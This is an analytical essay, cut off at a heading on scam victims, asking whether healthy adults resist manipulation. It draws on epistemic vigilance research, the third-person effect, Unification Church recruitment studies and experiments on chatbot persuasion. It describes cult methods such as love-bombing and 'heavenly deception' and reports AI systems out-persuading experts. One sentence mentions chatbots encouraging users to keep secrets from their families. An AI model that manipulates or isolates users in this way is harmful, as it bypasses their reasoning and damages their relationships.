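# Do healthy minds resist manipulation? Evidence from cults, scams, radicalization and persuasive AI

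## The belief that healthy adults resist manipulation, and how to test it

Many people believe that a mentally healthy adult of ordinary intelligence is hard to manipulate. On this view, people who join cults, send their savings to swindlers or take up extremist ideas had something wrong with them beforehand, such as an illness, a weak character or a very lonely life. The belief now also applies to chatbots, which can hold long, fluent conversations with anyone. If the belief is true, persuasive artificial intelligence (AI) endangers only a small number of vulnerable users, and the rest of the public needs little protection from it.

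The belief that healthy adults resist manipulation is too vague to test as it stands, because "healthy", "resist" and "manipulation" each have several meanings. Evidence against one version of the belief may not count against another.

### What the words mean

Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. A dentist persuades when she shows a patient an X-ray and recommends a filling. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or misleads a person's reasoning instead of giving them reasons to weigh. It often involves deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, as when a car seller winds back the odometer. But manipulation doesn't require deception. A man who asks his sister for a loan on the evening of their father's funeral, knowing she will find it hard to refuse, manipulates her even if everything he says is true.

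Coercion changes a person's options without changing their judgment. A landlord who threatens to evict a tenant unless she withdraws a complaint does not need her to agree with him. A fraudster may combine manipulation with coercion, beginning with lies and ending with threats. Someone who gives in to a threat may still have judged the situation well, so coerced compliance is poor evidence about how well minds resist manipulation.

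The Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" more narrowly, to mean offering reasons that people can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. The broad sense suits the experimental evidence better, because a chatbot that shifts someone's opinion may have used accurate facts, invented ones or a mixture. Simon's distinction still matters for interpreting the result, because an adult who changes their mind on hearing good evidence has not failed to resist manipulation.

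"Healthy" can mean that a person has no diagnosed mental disorder, or that their memory, attention and intelligence are in the ordinary range. In a more demanding sense, it means that a person responds to reasons, adopting a belief when the evidence supports it and dropping the belief when the evidence no longer does. This last sense makes the claim that healthy adults resist manipulation true by definition, because anyone who is fooled has failed to respond to reasons and so counts as unhealthy at that moment. A real test needs a measure of health that can be taken before the manipulation starts. The workable definition of a healthy adult is therefore an adult with no diagnosed mental disorder and ordinary cognitive ability. This definition is rough, because some people with a disorder never see anyone who could diagnose it, and researchers who study persuasion often do not ask about diagnoses.

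Vulnerability to manipulation can also be lasting, as with a psychotic disorder or dementia, or temporary, as with grief, isolation, lack of sleep or a move to a new city. Temporary vulnerability may be uncommon on any given day and still affect nearly everyone eventually. For illustration, if one adult in ten went through such a state each year, and each year were independent of the last, about 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰) would go through at least one within twenty years.

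### Three claims inside the belief

The strongest version of this belief, the immunity claim, is that manipulation hardly moves healthy adults at all. Researchers could test it by screening participants for mental disorders, exposing a random half of them to misleading or pressuring messages, and measuring how much their beliefs or behavior change. One properly replicated finding of a substantial change would refute the claim.

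The more modest minority claim holds that serious harm from manipulation falls almost entirely on an identifiable vulnerable minority. This could be true even if the immunity claim is false, because manipulation might influence most people slightly but seriously harm only a few. The relevant evidence comes from people who suffered serious harm. It would count against the claim if most of them had no lasting vulnerability, or if traits that researchers measured in advance poorly predict who will be harmed.

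A risk factor does not prove the minority claim, though it is easily mistaken for proof. Suppose 5 percent of adults have a condition that triples their risk of losing money to fraud. Among 1,000 adults, the 50 with the condition would produce as many victims as 150 people without it. They would therefore make up 150/1,100 of all victims, or about 14 percent, and the other 86 percent would not have the condition. For that 5 percent of adults to make up 90 percent of victims, the condition would have to multiply the risk by 171. So even if victims are "more likely" to be lonely or depressed, most of them may be neither.

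Defenders of the minority claim can also save it too easily, by counting as vulnerable anyone who was tired, bereaved or new in town when the manipulator arrived. Most people fit that definition at some point in their lives, and nobody could have predicted a year earlier who would fit it.

The human-limits claim is that healthy adults resist human persuaders, but it leaves open whether they would resist stronger ones. Evidence that ordinary con artists, recruiters and propagandists regularly succeed with healthy adults would count against it. A machine that outperformed every human persuader would not refute the claim, but would make it much less reassuring.

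### The case for resistance

The best argument for the belief is evolutionary. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, note that people depend heavily on what others tell them, although speakers and listeners rarely have exactly the same interests. A speaker gains by saying whatever produces the desired effect, true or false. If listeners accepted everything, speakers would exploit them until listening did more harm than good. Yet communication is everywhere in human life. Sperber and colleagues infer that a set of mental mechanisms, which they call epistemic vigilance, calibrates people's trust well enough for communication to benefit both sides on average.

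People can be vigilant in this sense and still trust others a great deal. Sperber and colleagues compare this vigilance to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians walk among strangers without fear, but they track where others are heading, mostly without noticing, and become more alert when somebody behaves oddly. A listener likewise monitors whether the source of a message is competent and well-meaning, and whether the content fits what they already know.

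Developmental studies reviewed by Sperber and colleagues support this. At 16 months, infants notice when someone uses a familiar word wrongly, and two-year-olds often try to correct statements they believe to be false. Three-year-olds prefer informants who are benevolent and who have been accurate before. By four, children can predict that a dishonest informant will give false information, even though such informants usually present themselves as kind and knowledgeable.

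The chief experimental evidence on the other side came from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who argued that people automatically accept what they hear and reject it only afterwards, if at all. Gilbert's team showed participants statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants distracted during the signal later tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody in the experiment had any reason to care what a Monishna is. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment in 2005 with statements whose falsity would matter to a listener, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. People seem to be less vigilant when nothing is at stake, rather than credulous in general.

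Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, developed the idea into a general case against human gullibility in the book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). Mercier prefers the term "open vigilance", because the same mechanisms that block harmful messages have to let useful ones through. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), Mercier argues that these mechanisms lead people to reject messages that clash with their prior beliefs. The book also argues from history that mass persuasion would be easy if people were gullible, but nearly always fails. Mercier's examples are medieval priests who despaired of their parishioners, Nazi propaganda that barely affected its audience, and campaign flyers and automated calls that have a net effect close to zero on American presidential elections. Mercier concludes that people are, if anything, too hard to influence, and reject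 sound advice on vaccines and climate as well as nonsense.

Mercier offers two explanations other than gullibility for strange beliefs. Some mistaken ideas are intuitive, such as the idea that the earth is flat, which matches what people see around them. Others are ideas that people profess without fully believing, in order to impress, annoy or please somebody. Advertising can also work on people who are not gullible. Many brands of soda or toothpaste are nearly identical, so a buyer loses nothing by choosing one because of a pleasant advertisement, while the company gains a great deal. *Book Review: Not Born Yesterday by Hugo Mercier*, on the website Traditions of Conflict, accepts this point but adds that if people respond to small cues because doing so is usually harmless, manipulators can exploit that tendency.

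These arguments refute the idea that the public believes whatever it hears, but they support the claim that healthy adults are immune to manipulation much less than they may seem to. The evolutionary argument is about averages. Listening to others has to be beneficial overall, which is possible even if some listeners lose everything. The historical argument is about messages sent to crowds, most of whom ignored them. A swindler who contacts 100,000 people and fails with 99.9 percent of them still has 100 victims, and the high failure rate doesn't imply that those 100 were ill.

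Vigilance is also limited because people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behavior. Sperber and colleagues report that this holds even after training, and even when the liar is three years old. People form an impression of trustworthiness from a face within a tenth of a second, and looking longer changes it little. A listener's protection comes mostly from background knowledge, the speaker's record and an idea of the speaker's motives. A stranger with a plausible story and no visible record gets around much of that protection. Mercier gives an example at the start of *Not Born Yesterday*. As a university student, he gave twenty euros to a man who said he was a hospital doctor and had lost his wallet and had no cab fare. The man handed him a business card, but no such doctor existed.

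Vigilance can also lapse in people who are normally vigilant. In *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness*, the anthropologist Pascal Boyer describes communities whose members seem to have moved from ordinary caution to recklessness about a particular belief and no longer welcome dissenters. One of the standard psychological explanations he lists is that people's performance lapses when they are inattentive, tired or drunk. These temporary vulnerabilities are common in people with no disorder.

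Finally, if vigilance evolved, it evolved as a defense against other humans, and Mercier accepts that the modern flow of information takes it outside the conditions it handles well. The argument therefore supports the human-limits claim more than any claim about persuaders in general.

### Why the feeling of resistance is weak evidence

Much of the belief's appeal comes from introspection, because most people can recall a sales pitch they saw through but few can recall one that worked on them without their noticing. In *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983), the sociologist W. Phillips Davison proposed that people exposed to a persuasive message in the mass media generally expect it to affect others more than themselves, and he described several small experiments that supported this hypothesis. He added, in a passage quoted in Adrian Monck's post *The Third Person Effect*, that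 people may act on this expectation, so a message can have consequences through people who merely expect it to affect others.

*Understanding the third-person perception* (Sun, Pan and Shen, 2008) combined 372 estimates from 106 studies and found that the gap persists across different research procedures. Its size depends on the kind of message and on the people respondents compare themselves to, for instance whether those people seem vulnerable.

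Moser, Paul and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the advertising portion of these data in *The first-person effect. A reconsideration of two meta-analyses*. For messages that people would be embarrassed to fall for, such as commercial and political advertisements, people rated others as more influenced than themselves by 0.83 standard deviations across 27 estimates. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating for others is higher than about 80 percent of the ratings people give themselves. For messages that reflect well on people who heed them, mainly advertisements for social causes, people rated themselves as *more* influenced than others by 0.47 standard deviations, though this figure is based on only seven estimates. A larger set of 33 estimates for public service announcements showed the same reversal, but it was much smaller, at 0.16 standard deviations.

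People report more influence when being influenced looks like a virtue and less when it looks like a weakness. If they could observe their own susceptibility, they would report it whether or not it was flattering. Self-reports of resistance therefore seem to reflect self-esteem at least as much as actual resistance.

However, the third-person effect does not show that people are easy to manipulate. People cannot all be less influenced than average, so some of them must be wrong, but they may be wrong about others rather than themselves. Davison thought that people overestimate the media's influence on others, and Mercier would agree. To show that people underestimate their own susceptibility, a researcher has to measure how much a message influenced them and compare that with how susceptible they thought they were.

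Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues came close to this in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), a set of three experiments with university students. The experiments used advertisements that relied on either a genuine expert on the product or a fake one, such as a model posing as a specialist. In the first experiment, a short lesson on telling the two apart made the fake authorities less persuasive and the genuine ones more so. In the second, students applied the lesson later, outside the laboratory, to advertisements they had not seen before.

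The third experiment concerned how vulnerable the students thought they were. One group received no lesson. A second learned the rule and heard that people like them were vulnerable. A third first judged an advertisement with a fake authority, then had to look back at their own answers. If they had found the advertisement even somewhat convincing, it had fooled them. This group resisted the most. A general warning was not enough, apparently because each student could assume it applied to somebody else.

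These results are mild evidence against the immunity claim. Students, whom people seldom think of as impaired, found fake experts convincing but did not consider themselves susceptible. However, only an opinion about an advertisement was at stake, the experimenters did not select participants by mental health, and a few minutes of instruction undid part of the effect. The experiments do undermine the argument "I would notice", because the people most confident that they would notice manipulation have the least reason to check for it.

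### How to read a persuasion experiment

Because introspection is unreliable, experiments with a control group give better evidence. Researchers randomly assign participants to receive a persuasive message or to a control group, which gets either no message or a placebo, such as a conversation on an unrelated subject. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including mental health. If their opinions then differ by more than chance would produce, the message caused the difference. Without a control group, a change in opinion might reflect the day's news, or participants might answer differently just because they were asked twice.

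Researchers often report the result as a percentage-point effect, which is the average shift on a scale from 0 to 100 among people who received the persuasion, compared with the control group. In an experiment that Simon describes, more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed political questions with one of 19 chatbot language models, and their attitudes moved by around 10 points on average. A shift of that size would take someone from mild opposition, at 40, to indifference, at 50. News reports sometimes wrongly treat it as converting 10 percent of the audience.

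In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose…* (2025), Zhongren Chen and colleagues tested whether a chatbot persuades better when it presents itself as a human. The difference was 0.00 points on their scale, with a standard error of 0.033. The standard error matters as much as the estimate, because roughly doubling it gives the range that the data allow. Here that range was about 0.065 points in either direction, so any real difference was tiny. Five weeks later, the difference was still only 0.018 points. Only a follow-up like this can show whether an effect lasts. The result also bears on vigilance towards the source, since knowing that the speaker was a machine gave participants no measurable protection.

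What an average cannot show is who moved. For each participant the effect of a message is the difference between two opinions, the one they hold after receiving it and the one they would have held without it. Researchers only ever observe one of the two. They can estimate the mean of these differences across a group, but many different patterns have the same mean. An average of 10 points could arise because

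- everyone moved by 10 points;
- one person in five moved by 50 points and the others did not move;
- half the participants moved 30 points towards the message and half moved 10 points away from it.

If the message was manipulative, the first pattern would refute the immunity claim. The second would fit the minority claim, provided that the people who were persuaded share some trait that identifies them beforehand.

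To tell such patterns apart, researchers look for moderators, which are characteristics of the person or setting that make an effect larger or smaller. They might compare the effect among participants with and without a history of depression, or among those who slept well and badly. This takes far more data than estimating the average effect. When a trait splits the sample in half, the standard error of the difference between the halves is twice that of the overall effect, so researchers need four times as many participants to measure the difference as precisely. For a trait that 5 percent of people have, the standard error is about 4.6 times as large, and the necessary sample grows about 21-fold. An experiment with a few hundred participants will therefore usually find no significant moderator among rare conditions, even if one exists. A finding that mental health did not predict who was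 persuaded provides little information unless the sample was very large.

### What would count as a superhuman persuader

The human-limits claim makes it important to know how strong a persuader can get. A superhuman persuader is a system that is clearly more persuasive than the best human persuaders. The definition uses the best humans because an ordinary salesperson is already more persuasive than most people.

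*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organization Forethought, sets out four rough tiers of persuasive ability. The lowest is the median human. The second is the median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson selling or a diplomat negotiating. The third is the human peak, for which Linch's examples include Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai in diplomacy and Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation. The fourth is a superhuman persuader, which would be meaningfully better than such people in several important respects.

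Linch defines persuasion very broadly, to include capturing attention, building relationships, founding ideologies and deceiving people, as well as winning arguments. Linch's best guess in autumn 2026 was that, by this standard, AI was somewhere between the median human and the median professional. Linch accepts the finding in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) that leading systems beat expert persuaders in conversation, but regards the set-ups as contrived and gives more weight to the modest effects that AI persuasion seems to have had outside the laboratory.

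That is a judgment call, as Linch acknowledges. The lack of visible impact is hard to interpret because successful manipulation may go unnoticed, and companies may not have tried to make their models as persuasive as they could be. The disagreement shows that "superhuman" means little unless the setting is specified. A system can be better than expert humans at shifting a stated opinion within fifteen minutes but much worse than a good recruiter at winning someone's loyalty over a year. Human recruiters have had much longer to practice, so evidence about them is the natural place to start testing how far healthy adults resist manipulation.

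## Joining and staying in high-control groups

A high-control group regulates its members' relationships, information, time and money. Most people call such groups cults, though many sociologists prefer "new religious movements" because "cult" is pejorative. People who join can lose their careers, their savings and contact with their families, which is a much larger change than a shift of opinion on a survey.

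The best-measured case is the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in Seoul in 1954. It became widely known in the West in the early 1970s, after Moon settled in the United States and toured the country. Converts believed Moon was the Messiah, spent long hours raising money in the street, and married partners he chose, sometimes people they shared no language with. Outsiders called them "Moonies", which members now find derogatory. The sociologist Eileen Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, describes the Western converts as disproportionately young, white, well educated and middle-class.

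Many parents could not believe that their adult children had chosen this life. *Religious Movements* (Barker, 1986) reviews two explanations that opponents of the new movements offered. Either the church had "brainwashed" its converts with techniques nobody could withstand, or the converts had been unusually weak to begin with. Both explanations let people keep believing that ordinary persuasion could never do this to a healthy adult.

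### From the street to the workshop

Recruitment often began with a conversation in the street. In a 1981 Spectator account of a British workshop weekend, a Finnish member recalls that she had been working in London for only a few weeks when another Finn recognized her nationality and showed her a leaflet. She joined almost at once. Nothing in the account suggests that she had a mental disorder, but being new to a foreign city is a typical temporary vulnerability.

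Most recruits took longer. A member would invite a promising contact to a meal and a talk at a church center, then to a two-day residential workshop. Guests who were still interested attended workshops lasting a week or more before they committed themselves. *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?* (2026), a survey of Italian psychologists, describes joining abusive groups in general as a similar series of small steps, which people often take without seeing where they lead. Someone who would never agree to give up a job for the church may well accept an invitation to dinner. By the time a recruiter asks for a large commitment, the guest has friends in the group and has spent a good deal of time there.

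*Tuna-fishing Messiah*, David Sexton's 1984 review of Barker's book *The Making of a Moonie*, summarizes the methods she described at the church's workshops. Members smothered guests with insincere affection, never left them alone, gave them no chance to reflect and withheld important information about the church. Barker got some of this treatment herself. Someone in Liverpool told her that she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". At a workshop in California, she recalls, members asked everyone before breakfast to recount their dreams, and then explained what the dreams really meant.

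An article in The New York Review of Books follows a convert named Chris, who became skilled at what the church called "love-bombing", or overwhelming a newcomer with warmth. He had also learned its doctrine of "heavenly deception", which held that members need not be honest with outsiders because outsiders belong to Satan's world. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter observed a workshop and noticed that each discussion group included enough church members to suppress dissenting views, often before anyone had voiced them. From conversations with church members around the United States, he estimated that deception had brought in about half of the new recruits in the early 1970s.

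Sexton reports that in Barker's own data, 18 percent of American members admitted they had not known they were joining Moon's church until after they had joined. Their recruitment was clearly manipulative, because it misled them about what they were joining. Other converts knew it was Moon's church and found its teaching attractive, so it would be wrong to treat every conversion as successful manipulation.

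The methods could also affect people who were on their guard, in ways that a count of converts would miss. *Were you brainwashed?* describes how the anthropologist Geri-Ann Galanti spent a week at one of the church's Californian camps, expecting to see brainwashing. She saw nothing that fitted the word, but she was struck by the "subtle, yet powerful, socialization techniques" members used to influence her.

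### What happened to a thousand guests

To learn how often recruitment worked, a researcher has to follow everyone who attended a workshop, including those who did not join. Barker could do this because the church offered her access. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) explains that she spent about two years securing her terms, which included independent funding and a complete list of British members so that she could choose interviewees at random. Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also lived in church centers for days or weeks at a time and gave questionnaires to members and control groups. BRIN, an archive of British religious statistics, lists 224 members, 217 workshop guests and 1,621 workshop applicants in her data.

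Throughout 1979, Barker tracked more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area. Ninety percent did not join the church, and most of those who joined left of their own accord within two years.

Some writers say that 90 percent of the guests had "no further involvement", but Barker says only that they did not become members, so some may have stayed in touch or attended another workshop. Accounts also differ over whether 8 or 10 percent joined for more than a week. Barker's figure of 90 percent who resisted implies about 10 percent. If most of these left within two years, fewer than 5 percent of the guests remained, which is consistent with the 4 percent that Sexton reports and the "less than 4 percent" reported elsewhere. Out of every 1,000 guests, roughly 900 never joined, 60 joined and left, and 40 were still full-time members two years later. Barker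 adds that Galanter got remarkably similar results when he followed 104 potential converts in the United States at around the same time.

Barker concluded that the church's techniques could be resisted and their effects reversed. The psychologist Michael Langone and other critics of high-control groups think the same numbers should worry people. They find it remarkable that almost 4 percent of those who attended a weekend workshop became full-time members. They compare this with the rallies of the evangelist Billy Graham, where about 1 percent of the audience came forward to commit themselves to Christ. Graham's converts then went home to their jobs and families instead of becoming missionaries, as Moon's did.

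The comparison is loose, because people who have agreed to spend a weekend at a workshop are probably more open to conversion than a stadium crowd. Crediting one weekend with the whole effect is also misleading, since recruits normally attended longer workshops and then lived among other members. But Langone's side is right that a method can be powerful without working on most people. A charity that persuaded one in ten of its dinner guests to give up their careers would be very persuasive. Barker's count refutes the idea she set out to test, that the workshops turned guests into robots, but it does not show that the guests who joined lacked some protection that other healthy adults have.

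The guests had also selected themselves. Recruiters approached many people who walked past or declined the invitation, so the success rate among the general public was far lower than 10 percent. Avoiding a workshop is useful, but it doesn't show that these people would have resisted one, because they were never exposed to the intense part of the process.

Barker could not compare the guests with similar people whom the church had turned away at random. This matters less than usual, because hardly anyone who missed the workshop would have joined the Unification Church another way. Recruitment therefore probably caused nearly all the joining she observed, although some converts might otherwise have found a different group.

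### Were the converts psychologically normal?

The minority claim would be stronger if some trait had distinguished joiners before they joined. Barker looked for one by comparing members with people who had nearly joined and with a control group. Sexton reports that members were not measurably "madder" or less educated than the others and showed no clear sign of special suggestibility. They had not been escaping unhappy homes either, and Barker thought a happy family background, if anything, made people more likely to join. British members had more in common with the British control group than with members from America or continental Europe.

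Barker did find that members tended to have gone through a dip in happiness and self-confidence later in life than is usual. She also asked people what their ideals had been when the church approached them, offering answers such as success in a career or spiritual fulfillment. The answer that best distinguished members from the others was "'Something' but did not know what". A vague wish for purpose may have made people receptive, but it is common among people in their early twenties and is not a disorder. Barker similarly notes that sociologists had listed so many reasons for joining, from idealism and adventure to dead-end jobs, that a reader might wonder why not all young adults were members.

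Galanter's psychological testing suggests poorer mental health. For *The "Moonies"* (1979), Galanter, Rabkin and colleagues gave a 216-item questionnaire to a representative sample of 237 members. Members' psychological well-being was below average for people of the same age and sex, and they reported significantly greater neurotic distress before their conversion. About 30 percent had received professional help for emotional problems and 6 percent had been hospitalized for them, which looks high for people so young.

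Barker nevertheless lists this study, together with Galanter's work on workshop guests, among those that found little evidence of abnormality. The two descriptions are compatible if "normal" means "not mentally ill". Members were unhappier than average, but most had never sought help. The figures for distress before conversion also depend on memory, because nobody had tested the members before they met the church. Converts have a reason to remember their old lives as miserable, since the contrast makes the conversion more meaningful.

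Studies of current members could make them look healthier than they were. Langone notes in *Research on Destructive Cults* that only 66 percent of the people contacted for one of Galanter's later surveys responded, and that committed members may have been reluctant to admit bad experiences, even to themselves. Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist who interviewed hundreds of current and former members of such groups, objected that members who live under constant observation cannot be expected to answer freely when the group helps administer the survey.

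Clinical samples have the opposite bias, because people who see a psychiatrist are more likely to be in distress, but even these samples include many healthy people. John Clark, a psychiatrist and prominent critic of cults, examined more than 60 people at various stages of involvement. He judged about 60 percent to have been substantially disturbed for years. He considered about 40 percent essentially normal and attributed their conversion to aggressive recruiting or an ordinary crisis of growing up. Singer put the normal share at about 75 percent. Neither had a motive to make the groups look harmless, though a clinician who believes that cults can capture anyone may be quicker to call a patient normal.

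Another measure is whether people had received psychological counseling before they joined. Across seven samples of current and former members of various groups, the proportion ranged from 7 percent in Barker's study to 62 percent in Sirkin and Grellong's, with a simple average of 38 percent. Sirkin and Grellong also surveyed a comparison group of young people who had not joined, of whom 33 percent had received counseling, so the joiners in their study were almost twice as likely to have had it. The average across the seven samples is close to the comparison group's figure, but this is weak evidence that joiners were no more troubled than anyone else, because the samples came from different places and periods.

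What former members say about their groups depends heavily on where researchers find them. In a survey of 426 former members by Conway, Siegelman and Coggins, about 70 percent had been through "deprogramming", in which someone, often hired by the parents, tried to break the convert's faith, sometimes after kidnapping them. In Langone's later survey of about 300, only 13 percent had been deprogrammed, and 60 percent had left without outside help. Barker reports that people who left on their own have repeatedly been less critical of their groups than people who were deprogrammed. Researchers who recruit through deprogrammers will therefore hear much more about mind control.

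Despite these biases, a large share of the people in both member surveys and clinical studies had no known disorder. This agreement is better evidence than any single percentage because the two kinds of study are biased in opposite directions. Joiners were probably somewhat more distressed than their peers on average, but diagnosable disorders do not explain most joining. *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?* reaches a similar conclusion about abusive groups in general, and emphasizes temporary vulnerabilities such as life transitions, family conflict and loneliness, along with an unmet need for meaning.

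### Why members stay

The serious harms of joining a high-control group, such as abandoning a degree or marrying a stranger, happen to people who stay, not to guests who leave after a weekend. It therefore matters whether these groups keep members with the same techniques they use to attract them.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton supplied the most influential account. He studied people who had gone through "thought reform" in communist China, where officials tried to remake the beliefs of prisoners and citizens. His eight themes describe an environment in which

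- the group controls what people hear and whom they talk to;
- leaders stage experiences that seem spontaneous or providential;
- members must strive for an impossible purity;
- they confess their failures to the group;
- the group treats its doctrine as beyond question;
- stock phrases cut off thought;
- the doctrine overrides members' own experience;
- the group decides whose existence has value.

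Singer adapted this account to groups that do not lock anyone up. She argued that confinement and violence were unnecessary and even counterproductive, because friendlier methods are cheaper and less obvious. In her account, the group first hides its aim and changes recruits in steps too small for them to notice. It fills their time and separates them from former friends, often getting them to leave school or work and hand over their money. They then depend on the group for company, income and approval. Members reward recruits for adopting the group's ideas and disapprove when they return to their old ones. The group treats any doubt as a fault in the doubter, so criticism does not change the doctrine.

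Barker, who rejects the brainwashing explanation, saw part of this mechanism in the Unification Church. Members found it almost impossible to discuss certain matters with outsiders, whom they regarded as satanic, or with each other, because a fellow member might feel obliged to report their doubts to a leader. Some talked to Barker because they saw her as neither an outsider nor a fellow member. People who cannot voice their doubts are less likely to learn that others share them. This kind of isolation also matters in violent extremist groups and when chatbots encourage users to keep secrets from their families.

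The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki shifted attention from how people join high-control groups to what makes it hard to leave. These exit costs include losing money, housing, a spouse, friends and a sense of purpose, as well as the fear of damnation. Someone leaves when the life they expect outside seems better than the life they have, even after accounting for the exit costs. A group can therefore keep an unhappy member by making it harder to leave. The sociologist Stephen Kent, whom Zablocki quotes, argues that brainwashing is a useful term for a way of keeping members rather than recruiting them.

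Former Jehovah's Witnesses show how much people can lose by leaving a group that does not confine them. Witnesses shun people whom the congregation has expelled, and often those who leave voluntarily. In *Grieving the Living*, a study based on former members' own accounts, people describe losing their families, their sense of belonging and their self-esteem. One of them calls the Witnesses "my tribe". Some had grown up in the faith rather than being recruited as adults, and they too lost a great deal by leaving.

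Marriage was one of the ties that bound members to the Unification Church. In *"Moonies" get married*, Galanter (1986) followed 305 engaged members for three years. By the end, 95 percent were still active in the church, and 85 percent had married the partners their leader had chosen. Their well-being remained below that of the general population, and those who deviated from the church's expectations were even more distressed. Galanter found that members' bonds with the group seemed to offset the distress of these unusual marriages, which helps explain why so many complied.

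Most of Barker's new recruits left within two years, while 95 percent of the members Galanter followed stayed. The church's hold on members may strengthen with time, but selection would produce the same pattern. Most people who were inclined to leave had gone before Galanter's study started, so he followed the members whom the church suited best. The two explanations are hard to separate because nobody can randomly make leaving harder for some members than for others.

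Belief also gave members a reason to stay. Barker's *Living Divine Principle* shows how the church's theology helped hold the community together, drawing on fieldwork in its English communities in 1976 and 1977. Members who think they are helping to build the Kingdom of Heaven have a reason to put up with long hours and separation from their families. For someone with that belief, staying is a sensible decision, even if recruiters instilled the belief dishonestly.

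### The dispute over brainwashing

Critics of the brainwashing theory objected mainly to its portrayal of converts as helpless victims. A critical analysis published by CESNUR, a center for studies on new religions, describes a model in which a "psychologically coerced" convert is as fully under someone else's control as a physical captive. The model emphasizes trance and hypnosis and plays down any motive that might have drawn the convert to the group. The psychologist Dick Anthony and the sociologist Thomas Robbins called this model "hard determinism" and contrasted it with the "soft determinism" of Lifton, who gave the individual a larger part in the change.

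The sociologist James Richardson added several objections. The classic studies were small, as Lifton had 40 subjects and described only 11 in detail. They also found that even captors who used force generally produced compliance more than lasting conversion, so a friendly weekend in the countryside would be unlikely to convert people more effectively. Many converts were seekers who were already trying to change their lives. If the techniques were as strong as their opponents believed, the groups should have grown large, but most remained small. More than 57,000 people joined the Children of God, later called The Family, over 25 years, but only about 3,000 adults were members at the end. Richardson also observed that the theory suited almost everyone involved, since it relieved parents and former members of responsibility and gave deprogrammers a justification for their work.

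Supporters of the theory reply that no responsible expert ever claimed mind control always succeeds, and that a technique can be real even if it fails on most people. They therefore define mind control by the conditions a group imposes rather than by its results. This definition answers the argument from low recruitment rates, but it also allows mind control to be present without working, so finding Singer's six conditions in a group does not show that they caused anyone to join or stay. To show that, researchers would need to compare groups that differ in these conditions but attract similar people.

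The dispute has lasted partly because the two sides mean different things by "brainwashing". Kent and Lindquist (2019), in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, examine the published exchanges between Zablocki and Anthony and find that participants disagree over whether the word refers to a psychological condition or a social program. Agreement was also harder because scholars testified for opposing sides in court, and some accepted funding or hospitality from the groups they studied. Barker admitted in a 1995 address that social scientists had sometimes withheld damaging information about new movements for fear that others would use it to justify deprogramming.

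The dispute over brainwashing matters less to whether healthy minds resist manipulation than its intensity suggests. Richardson holds that standard social psychology explains why people join and that no special technique is needed. If he is right, friendship, flattery, selective information and a sense of mission are enough to make some educated young adults reorganize their lives around a stranger's revelation. This is no more reassuring than the brainwashing theory, because these influences are everywhere.

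### What the case says about the three claims

This evidence counts strongly against the claim that healthy minds are immune to manipulation. About a tenth of the London workshop guests joined, recruiters used deception at least some of the time, and most converts had no known disorder. This does not fully refute the claim, because Barker did not screen guests for mental illness before the workshop, and no one knows how many would have joined after an honest presentation. But defenders of the claim would have to argue that the church's deception worked almost exclusively on troubled converts and that the healthy ones were persuaded rather than manipulated. Nothing in Barker's comparisons or the clinical studies suggests that the deception worked this selectively.

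The main problem for the minority claim is the difficulty of predicting who will become a lasting member. Suppose that Sirkin and Grellong's figures applied to the workshop guests, so that 33 percent of all guests and 62 percent of those who became lasting members had received counseling. If 4 percent of all guests became lasting members, the rate would be about 7.5 percent among guests who had received counseling, about 3.3 times the 2.3 percent rate among the rest. A parent who predicted lasting membership because a guest had received counseling would be wrong more than nine times out of ten, and 38 percent of lasting members would have had no counseling.

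However, the minority claim is about serious harm, not about joining. Galanter (1983), in *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts*, surveyed 66 people who had left the church. Twenty-three of them, about a third, reported serious emotional problems after leaving, but after an average of 3.8 years the former members had apparently reached a stable adjustment. Most kept some loyalty to the church and its beliefs. The third who struggled may have been those with earlier problems, which would support the claim, but Galanter surveyed them only after they left, and testing this would require measurements from before they joined.

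The deaths at Jonestown, Guyana, in 1978 do not settle whether healthy minds resist manipulation either. More than 900 followers of Jim Jones died after a ritual suicide that the community had rehearsed. Barker notes that some of the adults were reasonably well educated. But much of what happened was murder or coercion. Adults squirted cyanide down the throats of babies, nearly 300 of the dead were under 17, and several people had been shot while trying to escape. Nobody knows how many of the adults drank the poison willingly, or what their mental health was when they joined.

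The evidence supports a weaker form of the human-limits claim. Human recruiters failed with nine out of ten guests, even though the guests had come voluntarily and the recruiters had them to themselves for a weekend. Most of the converts soon left. Barker found that even among children raised in the church, a large majority of the first cohort had left. Healthy adults therefore often resist determined human persuaders, but not reliably enough for any one person to count on resisting.

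The church stayed small partly because people resisted and partly because recruiting them took so much labor. Members had to accompany every guest, flatter them and keep the conversation going for days, and about one guest in 25 became a lasting member. A persuader that could give the same attention to thousands of people at once would recruit far more of them, even if it were no more convincing.

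## Who falls for scams, and what changes when AI runs them

A fraudster, like a recruiter for a high-control group, has to win a stranger's trust. Fraud is easier to study because the harm can be measured in money and there is little doubt that manipulation caused it. People who invest in a fake trading platform don't know it is fake, whereas some of the Unification Church's converts knew what they were joining.

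Fraud would support the claim that manipulation works mainly on a vulnerable minority if the typical victim were old, alone and perhaps losing their memory, as many people imagine.

### Who reports losing money

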